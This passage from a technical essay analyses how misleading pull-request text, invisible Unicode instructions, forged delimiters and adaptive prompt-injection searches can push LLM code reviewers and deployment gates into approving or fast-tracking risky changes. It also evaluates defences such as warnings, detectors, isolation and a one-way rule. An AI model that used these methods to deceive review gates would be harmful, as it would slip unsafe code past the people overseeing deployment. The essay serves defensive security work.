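Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*. With persuasive pull request text and the code unchanged, Claude Sonnet 5 approved 13 of 159 vulnerable changes (8.2%) and GPT-5.5 approved 2 of 159 (1.3%), compared with 97% in the earlier study. Some of these changes might also have been approved with a neutral description, so persuasion may account for even fewer.

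The improvement cannot all be credited to the newer models. Gong and colleagues let their reviewers run the code before deciding and told them to inspect every changed part independently. Their persuasive text also appeared only in the title and description, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues had used commit messages and code comments too. A gate that makes a single call to a model, with no tools and a short prompt, lacks these advantages even if it uses the same model.

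*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at resisting superficial features than smaller ones. It tested models that judge whether a program is correct, in five programming languages, and such features swayed all of them. In one example, a claim of authority led a model to accept a faulty program that it had previously marked wrong. The more capable commercial models still did better overall in both main studies, and the open models in Shahriar and colleagues' work were about six times as susceptible to an author's reputation. A team that picks a small, cheap model for its gate should therefore expect more trouble from persuasive text than in the best published results.

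### From finding flaws to labelling risk

All these experiments asked models to find flaws or review code. None measured the effect on a label that determines a change's route to production, and there are reasons to expect the effect to differ there.

A description doesn't change whether code contains a vulnerability. The risk of deploying a change, however, depends partly on circumstances outside the diff, such as whether customers can see a new feature yet or whether the team can switch it off quickly. The author's description may be the gate's only source for these facts. When it is, the gate has a better reason than a vulnerability detector to rely on the text, and is less able to catch a false statement by checking the code.

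The starting detection rate differs too. The detectors in the controlled study flagged nearly everything under the neutral prompt, so they could become much less inclined to flag and still miss little. A deployment gate can't start there, because it has to let most ordinary changes through. If a gate caught half of all risky changes, and a reassuring description cut its odds of flagging one by a factor of 2.8, as the strongest reassurance did for Opus 4.5, its detection rate would fall from 50% to about 26%. This extrapolates from a different task, but it shows that a reassurance that lowers detection by seven points when the rate is near 100% can lower it much more when the rate is near 50%.

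Persuasive descriptions may influence some risk labels less than they influence a search for flaws. Vercel's gate treats any change to payments or authentication as HIGH, whether or not the code contains a mistake. If the diff edits a function that charges a customer's card, the model can recognise the category from the code, so a soothing description has little opportunity to change the label. It has much more opportunity with the thirty-day log-in, because that diff changes one number in a settings file and the model must first decide whether the number has anything to do with authentication.

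## When misleading text triggers a faster deployment

*Expedited deployment* is a route to production that shortens or skips review, waiting time or gradual rollout. Teams normally reserve it for urgent fixes. A description that gets a risky change labelled LOW can let that change skip review. If the gate can also label a change urgent, and the decision policy sends urgent changes through expedited deployment, a misleading description can get code to every customer within minutes.

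### What the fast route leaves out

Teams have good reasons for keeping a faster deployment route. Suppose the thirty-day log-in has been live at the online shop for months when thieves start buying goods on stolen laptops that are still logged in. Rolling back would undo months of other work, so an engineer has to write a fix. If the team used a canary deployment to release the fix to 1% of customers for a day, the other 99% would stay exposed for that day.

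Tools differ in how much review and testing they let an urgent change skip. Mergify, a service that automates merging, gives an example rule that normally requires two approving reviews, but accepts one if the pull request has a hotfix label and its author is an engineering manager. Trunk's *Emergency pull requests* describes a merge that bypasses the *merge queue*, which tests changes in turn before they enter the main branch. Trunk warns that this skips all safety checks, and recommends moving the urgent change up the queue instead, so that it waits less but is still tested.

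With all its options on, the *emergency pull request probot app* for GitHub responds to an emergency label by approving the pull request, bypassing the required approvals and checks to merge it, opening an issue for a later audit, and alerting the team's chat. The app can also add the label itself when a set phrase appears in the pull request's description or in a comment. A team can choose to restrict this to members of a named group.

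Low-trust text can already trigger a merge without a language model. An LLM gate would act on the text's meaning instead of checking for an exact phrase, so an attacker would no longer need to know the phrase.

### Why the diff seldom shows urgency

The shop's emergency fix changes the session length from 30 back to 1. An engineer who preferred shorter sessions would submit the same diff. The thefts make the fix urgent, but nothing in the code records them. Unless the team supplies other evidence, the low-trust text is the gate's only evidence of the thefts.

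A dishonest author can exploit this with the original edit, which changed the 1 to a 30. She could call it an urgent fix for customers who lose their shopping baskets when the site logs them out. The code is consistent with that explanation, and checking the explanation would mean looking at customer complaints.

Under Vercel's criteria, even an urgent repair to log-in security has to wait for a human. A team that can't accept this delay may exempt security fixes. A change that falsely claims to fix a vulnerability would then bypass the rule meant to catch it.

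Text is tempting evidence because it can help a model recognise a security fix. *COMMITSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a commit whose whole message was "fixed #2574". Its diff moved a statement that advances a counter. Given only the message and the diff, DeepSeek-V2.5 took the change for refactoring. The linked issue reported a *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. When the researchers also supplied the issue and the surrounding function, the same model recognised the change as a security fix.

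The CommitShield tool automates this by collecting the issue, the pull request and the comments, having the model write a fuller description, and adding code from the functions the change affects. The researchers tested it on 681 vulnerability fixes and 1,118 other commits, all in C or C++. It found 96% of the fixes, and 81% of the commits it flagged were real fixes. With only the basic commit information, the model found 94% of the fixes and 62% of its flags were correct, so the extra material mostly reduced false alarms.

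Wu and colleagues added prose and code together, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the prose. Even honestly written text doesn't always help. VulCurator, an older tool that reads commit messages as well as code, found 19% of the fixes, while a related tool that reads only code found 22%.

CommitShield would be a poor design for a gate that lets some changes deploy faster. It uses its description of the commit to select the relevant parts of the diff and discards the rest before making its final judgment. This is sensible for finding fixes in a cluttered commit, but in a gate, an attacker could write only about the harmless part of a change, and CommitShield might then discard the harmful part.

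CommitShield was also not tested on the case that matters most here, a commit that falsely claims to fix a vulnerability. When the researchers collected ordinary commits, they excluded any whose description contained words typical of vulnerability fixes. A gate that relies on wording could miss a real fix with a terse message, like the one in their example, and expedite an ordinary change that someone has falsely described in alarming terms.

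The security company Snyk uses language models for similar work, but it sends the results to its analysts. Snyk's *Enhanced Vulnerability Detection with AI* describes a classifier that checks the commits in a new package release for fixes to a given vulnerability. It has found more than 500 previously unflagged fixes and now finds about 30 a month. Another classifier checks events such as GitHub comments for signs of new vulnerabilities. Snyk reports that allowing this classifier to answer "maybe" raised the share of real vulnerabilities it caught from 95% to nearly 100%.

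That preference suits Snyk because a false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time. If the same answer triggered a faster deployment, a false alarm could put an unreviewed change into production, so a team would want the model to label a change a security fix only on strong evidence. A classifier that works well for finding vulnerabilities may therefore need different tuning before a team uses it to decide what to deploy.

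### Waiting periods and the security exception

Security updates to outside packages already skip the wait of a few days that ordinary updates go through after release.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* uses an attack from September 2025 to explain the wait. An attacker phished one npm maintainer's credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. npm removed those versions after roughly two hours. An automated update tool could have proposed them to a team well before then.

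Dependabot now waits by default until a release is at least three days old, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced on 14 July. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and says that a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. The review can't include attacks that nobody has discovered, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems.

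Security updates skip the waiting period. They are also exempt from the limit of five open pull requests that Dependabot applies to ordinary updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot options reference*. Renovate, another update bot, also exempts security updates from its waiting period, according to its *Minimum Release Age* page.

The exception is safer than it sounds because the bots respond to a published alert that the version a project uses is vulnerable. A publisher can't trigger it merely by writing "urgent security fix" in the release notes. However, the team still loses the protection of waiting before it adopts the new version.

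Renovate is similarly cautious about release dates. It requires the date to come from the registry or other data source, because a publisher who controlled the date could make a new release look old. Since version 42, it has also waited when the date is missing, whereas earlier versions proposed the update immediately. Vercel's default to LOW instead lets a change proceed.

These rules can still fail. If someone moves an existing GitHub tag to new code, Renovate may measure the age from the original release and let the update through immediately. VulnCheck's *Renovate before 44.3.1 authentication bypass via digest updates* describes a related flaw involving *digests*, fingerprints that identify the exact contents of a package. Earlier versions of Renovate opened pull requests for new digests before the waiting period ended. These pull requests carried a pending check, but a team's pipeline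 might already have run the new code.

If an LLM gate reads the release notes in a Dependabot pull request to decide whether an update is urgent, the publisher regains the influence that the alert system had withheld.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 changes a week, of which 10 are real emergencies. Its gate marks 95% of the emergencies as urgent, along with 0.5% of the other 990 changes. In an average week, that gives 9.5 correct urgent labels and about 5 false ones. The gate correctly labels about 99.5% of all changes, but about a third of its urgent labels are wrong.

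Now one of the 990 changes comes from an attacker, whose text raises its chance of an urgent label from 0.5% to 60%. The expected number of false labels becomes

989 × 0.005 + 0.60 ≈ 5.5,

up from 4.95. Chance alone moves the weekly count by about two in either direction, so nobody would notice. Even if he sent one such change every week, and the team knew its old average exactly, it would need more than a year of counts before the rise stood out clearly from chance.

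The attacker's prospects have changed far more than that average. *Exposure* means the share of users who receive a harmful change multiplied by the hours before the team detects it, so exposing everyone for one hour counts as 1. Suppose detection takes two hours. The normal route reaches 1% of users in that time, and review stops half of all bad changes, so the expected exposure is 0.5 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.01. The fast route has no review and reaches everyone, so the exposure is 1 × 2 = 2.0.

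If q is the chance of an urgent label, the change's expected exposure is

E = (1 − q) × 0.01 + q × 2.0.

At q = 0.005, E is about 0.02. At q = 0.60 it is about 1.20, some sixty times as much.

The assumed 60% may be too high, since some recent models resist misleading text well. In Gong and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 approved vulnerable changes at a rate close to 8%. At q = 0.08, exposure would be about 0.17, still more than eight times the starting value.

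The sixty-fold increase also depends on which steps the fast route skips and how soon somebody notices the harm. The last row of the table assumes that nobody notices the flaw for 30 days and that the normal route expands from 1% of users to all users after one day.

| Fast route and detection time | Exposure by normal route | Exposure by fast route | Expected exposure at q = 0.5% | Expected exposure at q = 60% | Increase |
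|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips review and gradual rollout; 2 hours | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 60 times |
| Skips only gradual rollout; 2 hours | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.015 | 0.60 | 40 times |
| Skips only review; 2 hours | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 1.6 times |
| Skips both; 30 days | 348 | 720 | 350 | 571 | 1.6 times |

When the team detects harm quickly, gradual rollout provides most of the protection, so losing it accounts for most of the increase. A flaw that a canary misses, such as the thirty-day log-in, would reach every user before anyone noticed by either route, unless a reviewer stopped it. For such a flaw, the ratio falls to 1.6, but the attacker's text adds about 221 to the expected exposure, compared with 1.2 in the first row.

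The example assumes fewer false alarms than a real gate might produce. Based on Wu and colleagues' figures, CommitShield flagged about 14% of ordinary commits as security fixes. At that error rate, a gate would mark more than 130 ordinary changes urgent every week, and the attacker's change could sometimes get that label without any lying.

None of the public attacks on Nx, Cline, Datadog or the coding agents in Comment and Control worked by getting a gate to treat a change as urgent. No known incident confirms the concern about expedited routes, so it rests on the experiments with misleading text and on arithmetic like this.

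### What a slow fix costs

The same gate misses 5% of the ten real emergencies each week, or one every two weeks. Suppose each emergency involves a flaw that already exposes every user, and when the gate misses one, the fix goes to only 1% of users for a day before it reaches everyone. Each miss then leaves nearly all users exposed for an extra 24 hours, which counts as about 24 on the scale above, so misses add an average of about 12 a week. With no fast route, all ten fixes would be delayed, adding about 240 a week.

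The fast route thus saves about 228 a week, far more than the 1.2 that one attack adds when detection takes two hours. If detection takes 30 days, a single attack adds about 221 and nearly cancels the week's saving. The scale counts only users and hours, though. An hour's exposure to an accidental flaw that no criminal has found is much less dangerous than an hour's exposure to one that an attacker planted and is ready to use. If a serious flaw is under active attack, even a short delay could be very harmful.

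Delay can also be dangerous when criminals don't yet know about a flaw. Wu and colleagues note that a project often commits a fix some time before it discloses the vulnerability, which leaves time for an attack. Anyone who reads a public repository in that period may work out the flaw from the fix while users are still running the old version.

Misleading text can also delay a deployment. If the gate reads comments, somebody could describe an urgent repair as cosmetic and keep a security hole open a little longer. People are more likely to notice this mistake than a change that goes out too quickly, which nobody complains about. The engineer who wrote the fix knows that it is stuck and can call a colleague, at least during working hours.

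Teams that impose waiting periods eventually run into the drawbacks of delay. In a discussion at Atlantis (2024), an open-source project, a participant objected that a ten-day wait for dependency updates could delay security fixes, and suggested five days instead. Renovate's exception partly addresses this objection, but a fix qualifies only after someone has published an alert.

The package manager pnpm can refuse releases until they reach a minimum age. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, by a developer who writes as codenote, describes how urgent React patches arrived while the team's minimum age was one day. Someone might have forgotten to restore the setting if the team had changed it for every package, so the team exempted only React and three related packages by name. This let the patches in immediately, but any malicious release of those packages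 will also skip the wait while their names remain on the list.

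## Filters, warnings and hardened models, and how to test them

Descriptions sometimes help a gate, so many teams would like to keep them in the prompt without letting them do harm. Teams can clean the text, mark where it begins and ends, warn the model about it, screen it with a second model, or choose a model trained to resist stray instructions. Engineers developed most of these defences to stop prompt injection, and they are much less useful against a framing attack, such as calling the thirty-day log-in a tidy-up, because that description contains no instructions.

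### Characters that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to written characters, includes some that are invisible. An attacker can use these to write an instruction that the model receives but people can't see.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions that contained instructions, hidden in encoded characters, to give a different answer. Without tools, no model obeyed in more than 17% of cases, and when the prompt gave no hint about how to decode the characters, none obeyed in more than 1.1%. With a tool for running code, Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 17% to 71% and GPT-5.2's from 0.1% to 21%. Most of those trials included decoding hints that an outsider could not normally supply. Removing a gate's tools seems to make this kind of hidden text much less effective, though it doesn't prevent a false LOW in general.

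Vercel removes three kinds of character from everything its classifier reads: tag characters, which invisibly mirror the ordinary alphabet; variation selectors, which alter the look of the preceding character; and overrides that reverse the displayed order of text. Phamous and colleagues don't mention zero-width characters, which carried half of Graves's hidden instructions. A filter can't delete all zero-width characters, because some Indian scripts and emoji need them, so Graves recommends looking for the patterns that encodings use. The omission probably matters little for a classifier without tools.

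Cleaning the diff is riskier than cleaning the description, because the model then reviews a cleaned copy while the pipeline builds the original. Characters that reverse the display order of text can hide a vulnerability in source code, a long-known problem, and a gate that strips them also removes the evidence. It would be safer to clean only the prose and have a fixed rule send any diff that contains such characters to a human.

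### Marking where the untrusted text begins

A team can put markers around the description and tell the model that everything between them is data. This helps the model keep track of a long prompt, but the markers are ordinary tokens, so an attacker can imitate the closing marker. Vercel considered three defences of this kind and rejected them all.

*Salted XML tags* are markers with a random string in their names, so that an attacker can't guess how to close them. Phamous and colleagues object that the tags suit chatbots better than classifiers and that they break *prompt caching*, in which the provider reuses its work on the unchanged part of a prompt. Neither reason is convincing. A classifier's prompt also has a boundary that text can imitate, and Vercel tests for this. The team could still cache its fixed instructions by putting the random string after them, and the system is cheap to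 run anyway.

Vercel also decided against escaping, which replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes so that the text can't form a tag. Code is full of angle brackets, so escaping would mangle the diff the model reads. That is a good reason not to escape the diff, but the title and description are mostly prose, so escaping them would do little harm.

The *sandwich defence* repeats the team's instructions after the untrusted text, in case the model has stopped following them. Vercel rejected it because published attacks had beaten it between 5.5% and 85.6% of the time, and more than 95% when the attackers adapted to it. The same objection applies to salted tags. Even if nobody can forge the tags, they only mark which words are untrusted, and the model still reads those words.

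### Telling the model to ignore the description

PR-Agent, an open-source review tool, tells its model that commit messages and descriptions may be unreliable, but leaves them in the prompt. Shahriar and colleagues tested two such warnings against their combined attack, which used a prestigious author's name, a framing statement and a report of passed checks. The weak warning told the model to judge only the code's logic and disregard metadata and comments. The strong one listed the fields, said that the person submitting the code had written them all, and told the model to infer nothing about safety from them.

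The table shows how often the attack turned a correct verdict of "vulnerable" into "safe".

| Model | No warning | Weak warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
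| GPT 5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences fail. That is fair for the five open models and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse with either warning, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. But it is too harsh for the other two models. The strong warning, which is only a few sentences long, cut the attack's success by 87% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 73% on GPT 5.2.

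But the experiment can't show why the warning helped. It counted verdicts only on vulnerable functions that the model had already flagged, so a model that flagged everything after the warning would have had a perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already flagging about 80% of harmless functions under a neutral prompt. The warning may have made it disregard the description, or may just have made it more suspicious of all code, which in a deployment gate would send far more harmless changes to reviewers. Running the same warnings on the harmless functions would have shown which it did.

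This goal is also odd, because if the warning worked perfectly, the description would have no effect on the label and the team would gain nothing by including the description.

### Twelve published defences under attack

An *injection detector* is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and flags anything that looks like an attack. Developers can also train the main model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows the team's prompt and disregards orders in the data. Both approaches often do well against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines how defences perform when attackers can adapt to them.

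They attacked twelve defences with software that repeatedly rewrote its attacks based on the results, and in some cases also with people from an online contest that drew more than 500 participants. Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user is the attacker.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
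| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the task after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
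| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret after reading the text | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing such defences, found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for nearly all the defences it tested. It also found that many defences that did well on one benchmark did badly on another.

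Most of these experiments tried to make an agent misuse its tools. The attack on Data Sentinel is closer to an attack on a deployment gate, because it targeted a classifier. The researchers got the classifier to do a different classification task from the one it had been given, with over 80% accuracy. Its answers kept a valid form, so a gate's output check would have accepted them. MELON compares tool calls, so it would not help a gate that only outputs a label and makes no tool calls.

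Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, its confidence score. A stranger sending one pull request has neither, but an employee who can read the gate's prompt can build a private copy and attack it for as long as they like. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and in a gate an alarm need only trigger a human review.

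None of these defences addresses framing directly. The phrase "routine tidy-up" is a claim and contains no instruction, so a detector finds no instruction to flag, and training a model to rank instructions by source doesn't cover it. Developers generally want models to use claims they find in documents.

### Results on newer models

Resistance to fixed attacks has improved greatly since then. Developers use a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people write injections against leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon as showing that attacks carried over from the contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

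Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger test. In each of 100 scenarios, a model was using tools on a user's behalf, and text returned by one tool was designed to make it call an unrelated one. The calls were harmless, such as recording somebody's blood pressure after booking a tutor, so the model could not resist just by recognising danger. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams developed attacks for each scenario, sharing notes and copying one another's best attempts, with up to 320 attempts in all.

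When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, another copy of Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 of the scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model, resisted the first 150 in 34 scenarios and all 320 in 10. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted all 320 in just one scenario. Google had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, so deployed Gemini products may do better.

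A team could easily have missed Argon's weakness, because its apparent security depended on which model the attacking agent ran on. When the agent ran on any of three smaller Gemini models, no attack succeeded in any scenario within 150 attempts.

This study is more relevant to gates than most because its target was harmless, and LOW is also an ordinary answer, unlikely to seem alarming to any model. The gate is an easier target in one respect: the agents had to produce an exact tool call with the right arguments, while someone attacking Vercel's classifier needs one of two labels. However, a gate also receives the diff, and a flagrantly dangerous diff may outweigh anything in the text.

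In one of the smaller experiments, Argon's resistance at 150 attempts fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could read Argon's reasoning. Vercel posts its classifier's rationale on every pull request. This reveals less than full reasoning, but an attacker can still learn from it which evidence to explain away. In another experiment, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies, and Gemini resisted the attacks in 35% of scenarios. That fell to 5% when the agents could record each success and use it in later scenarios. A gate uses the same prompt for every change, so attackers could apply what they learned from one attempt to the next in much the same way.

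*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine model configurations against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that worked was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. This method doesn't work for a deployment gate, because code can check an answer for a known secret, but to detect a false LOW label it would already need the correct one.

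### Swapping the text

A team can measure how much its gate depends on descriptions by comparing M(p, d, t₀) with M(p, d, t₁), where t₀ is an accurate, plain description of the diff d and t₁ is a reassuring description of the same diff.

Suppose the online shop collects 300 past changes that its engineers agree were risky. With accurate descriptions, the gate labels 240 of them HIGH and 60 LOW. With reassuring descriptions, 24 of the 240 drop to LOW and 4 of the 60 rise to HIGH. The reassuring text reverses 10% of the correct labels, and the number of false LOWs rises from 60 to 80.

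To allow for variation between runs, the shop also runs the accurate descriptions a second time, and 5 labels drop while 4 rise. *McNemar's test*, which Shahriar and colleagues applied to their own paired verdicts, checks whether the split between the two directions of change is too uneven to be chance. If the reassuring text had no overall effect, each of the 28 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur about once in 5,500 tests.

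Evaluators need to count changed verdicts separately in each direction, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. In Shahriar and colleagues' test on vulnerable C and C++ functions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared indifferent to an author's reputation, but 27 of its verdicts changed, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other.

The shop should run the same test on several hundred safe changes to see whether adding a warning to the prompt reduced the text's influence or only made the gate rate changes as riskier in general. At Vercel's price of 5.4 cents an assessment, testing 300 changes three times with each of two descriptions would cost about $97.

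### What zero failures can show

If the gate had passed every one of those trials, the shop still couldn't conclude that the text has no influence. Let p be the true chance that a reassuring description turns a HIGH into a LOW. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

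The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. No failures in 300 trials gives a bound of about 1%, and none in 3,000 gives about 0.1%. For Vercel's 671 changes without a revert, the rule gives 0.45%, slightly below the company's 0.6% because Wilson's formula is more conservative here. The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, which require the exact formula. For n = 3, the exact formula gives 63%.

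Vercel's test suite has three injection scenarios, which cover invisible characters, XML tags and code comments. The company deploys a new version of the classifier only if it gets all three right. Phamous and colleagues don't claim that this proves much, and they cite Nasr and colleagues' results as a reason not to rely on any one defence. Even the 63% bound would be too generous, because it assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of attacks. Vercel's engineers chose them and can revise the prompt until it passes. Repeating the tests would only measure performance on the same three texts more precisely. The suite is useful for catching an update that reopens a known hole, but it includes no framing attacks.

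The bound also applies only to a single attempt. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who made 150 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%, chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who used earlier attempts to improve later ones, as Kurakin and colleagues' agents did, could have a higher chance.

A test for this threat has to include a search for text that makes the gate lower its label. The team would take risky changes that the gate labels HIGH, let a tester or an attacking model rewrite only the text, and report how many changes are still labeled HIGH after a stated number of attempts. The result will depend on how skilled the tester or model is. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. A failed search is therefore evidence only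 about attackers no better than the one the team used.

Phamous and colleagues describe the worst outcome of a successful attack as the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request. This understates the harm, because an attacker would be trying to get a high-risk change labelled LOW. At Vercel's price, 320 attempts on a single diff would cost only about $17, plus the cost of the attacking model.

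## Keeping low-trust text out of the decision

Testing a deployment gate with misleading descriptions shows how it handles those descriptions, but the team can only estimate how it would handle others. The team can get a firmer guarantee by designing the pipeline so that low-trust text either never reaches anything that makes the decision or can only make the decision stricter.

### Isolation

Let x be the code in a proposed change, m the low-trust text that comes with it, and a the authenticated facts, such as which account opened the pull request. (Earlier formulas called these d, t and f.) D(x, m, a) is the action that the whole pipeline takes, so it covers the decision policy as well as the model. The pipeline has *isolation* if, for any x and a,

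D(x, m, a) = D(x, m′, a) for every m and m′.

Swapping one description for another then never changes what happens to the code, a kind of property computer scientists call *noninterference*. A model's answer can vary from run to run, so for an LLM gate the equation has to compare the probabilities of approval with m and with m′, which must be equal.

The definition also covers indirect routes. A gate that ignores the pull request description still fails to meet the definition if it reads a summary of the pull request by another model that read the description. A policy that searches the branch name for "hotfix" also fails to meet it.

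A team can check isolation without running the model. The online shop could build the gate's prompt for the thirty-day log-in change twice, with two different descriptions, and compare the results character by character. The description can't affect the label if the prompts are identical, the policy reads no text, and the model has no tool for fetching the pull request. This check is conclusive for that change, while 300 trials with misleading descriptions could only estimate the description's effect.

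Isolation doesn't make a gate accurate. A gate that approved everything would have it.

### The one-way rule

Some descriptions contain useful warnings, and a team can keep those without letting reassurance count. Rank the possible actions by how permissive they are, from holding a change for review, through approving it for gradual rollout, to deploying it at once. Let D₀(x, a) be the action the pipeline would take if it never received any low-trust text. The *one-way rule* requires

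D(x, m, a) ≤ D₀(x, a) for every m.

The simplest way to satisfy it is to make two decisions, one from the code and authenticated facts alone and another, D₁, that also uses the text, and then take the stricter:

D(x, m, a) = min(D₀(x, a), D₁(x, m, a)).

The smaller of two values can't exceed either of them, so the rule holds even if an attacker controls D₁ completely. The attacker's text can at most avoid the extra checks that the text-reading half would have added. This guarantee is deduced from the formula, not from experiments, and it depends on ordinary code taking the minimum. If a team instead gives one model all the text and tells it to use the description only to raise the risk, the model may not comply.

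The comparison is with D₀, the code-only decision, not with the decision a blank description would get. If the text-reading half holds every change with a blank description, a developer may get a change through by writing a few sentences, but only if the code-only decision also allows it.

The rule adds to reviewers' work. If D₀ would let 600 of 1,000 changes skip review and D₁, the text-reading half, holds 30 of those, people have 30 more changes to read. Anyone whose words reach D₁ can also delay a change, so a public project would do well to keep strangers' comments out of D₁'s input.

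### Removing the text from successful attacks

The best evidence for withholding text comes from Alexopoulos and colleagues. They used tailored descriptions to get Claude Code and CodeRabbit to accept 32 of 33 changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities. They then resubmitted the same code with some or all of the persuasive text removed.

Removing the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. Also removing the commit message and code comments restored it in 12 of the other 16. The last four had also passed with neutral text, so persuasion doesn't explain them. Three resulted from the bug in CodeRabbit's software, and the fourth involved a vulnerability that affects only a configuration its makers advise against.

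The researchers also tested which text mattered. The table shows how many changes each reviewer still failed to reject.

| Text removed | Claude Code, of 17 changes | CodeRabbit, of 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| None, but with neutral text throughout | 1 | 3 |

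A team using CodeRabbit would have gained little by hiding only the description. One of its cases still passed when only the code comments remained, and another passed when only the commit message remained, so either could be persuasive on its own. Three of the 16 changes that survived the first removal received a cautious verdict rather than a clear approval, so a gate that sent uncertain changes to a person would have caught those too.

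The experiment removed text only from vulnerable changes, so it doesn't show how many harmless changes a reviewer used as a gate would reject without the author's explanation. The reviewers could also search the project's history, which contained the original fix for each vulnerability, so they might do worse on a new flaw, with or without that explanation.

Withholding the text also does not stop an attacker from resubmitting a rejected change. The researchers took the 29 changes that reviewers had rejected when the accompanying text was neutral and resubmitted each one ten times. Four of the 29 passed at least once, and 18 of the 290 reviews ended in acceptance. Revising the text was far more effective than repetition, since 28 of the 29 passed when the attacker could revise it after each rejection for up to ten rounds.

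If the shop's gate reruns whenever somebody edits the description, each edit gives a risky change another chance to be labelled LOW, even though the model never reads the new text. The shop could store one verdict for each diff and reuse it. An attacker could still get a fresh verdict by adding a blank line, so the shop could also have a person review every later version of a pull request once the gate has labelled it HIGH.

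### Prose inside the diff

Comments, file names and *strings* (quoted text in a program) are part of x, so isolation from m does not remove them.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found a case in which a comment got past the reviewer CodeRabbit by fooling a text search, not by persuading a model. To check that a web page made certain fields safe before displaying them, CodeRabbit searched the code for the function that does this. The attacker had written the function's name and the field's name in a comment. The search matched the comment, CodeRabbit withdrew its objection, and the page stayed vulnerable. A search that parsed the code and skipped comments would have avoided the false match.

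A program can usually strip comments reliably, and most comments have no effect when the software runs. Some do affect the build, for example by making a checking tool skip the next line, so a fixed rule should send a person any change that adds such a comment. It would also make sense to strip only the comments that a change adds, because those already in the main branch have been through the team's own process. If a comment above the shop's session setting warns engineers not to raise it, the gate's input should include that warning, even if the developer's change deletes it.

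Strings are harder to remove because some, such as database queries and web addresses, determine what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* found that superficial features, including variable names, can sway a model that judges code. Replacing each name with a neutral placeholder would remove the author's wording, but the code given to the shop's gate would then show only that some number had changed from 1 to 30. A name such as "session_days" may be the only evidence that the number controls log-ins.

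To apply the one-way rule, the shop can run the gate on the diff with the new comments stripped, run it again on the full diff, and keep the stricter label. At Vercel's price, the second run would add about five cents per change. The protection is partial because names and strings would still reach both runs, so the author keeps some influence through the code.

### A separate reader with a fixed set of answers

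*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for agents to use untrusted text while limiting what it can do. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

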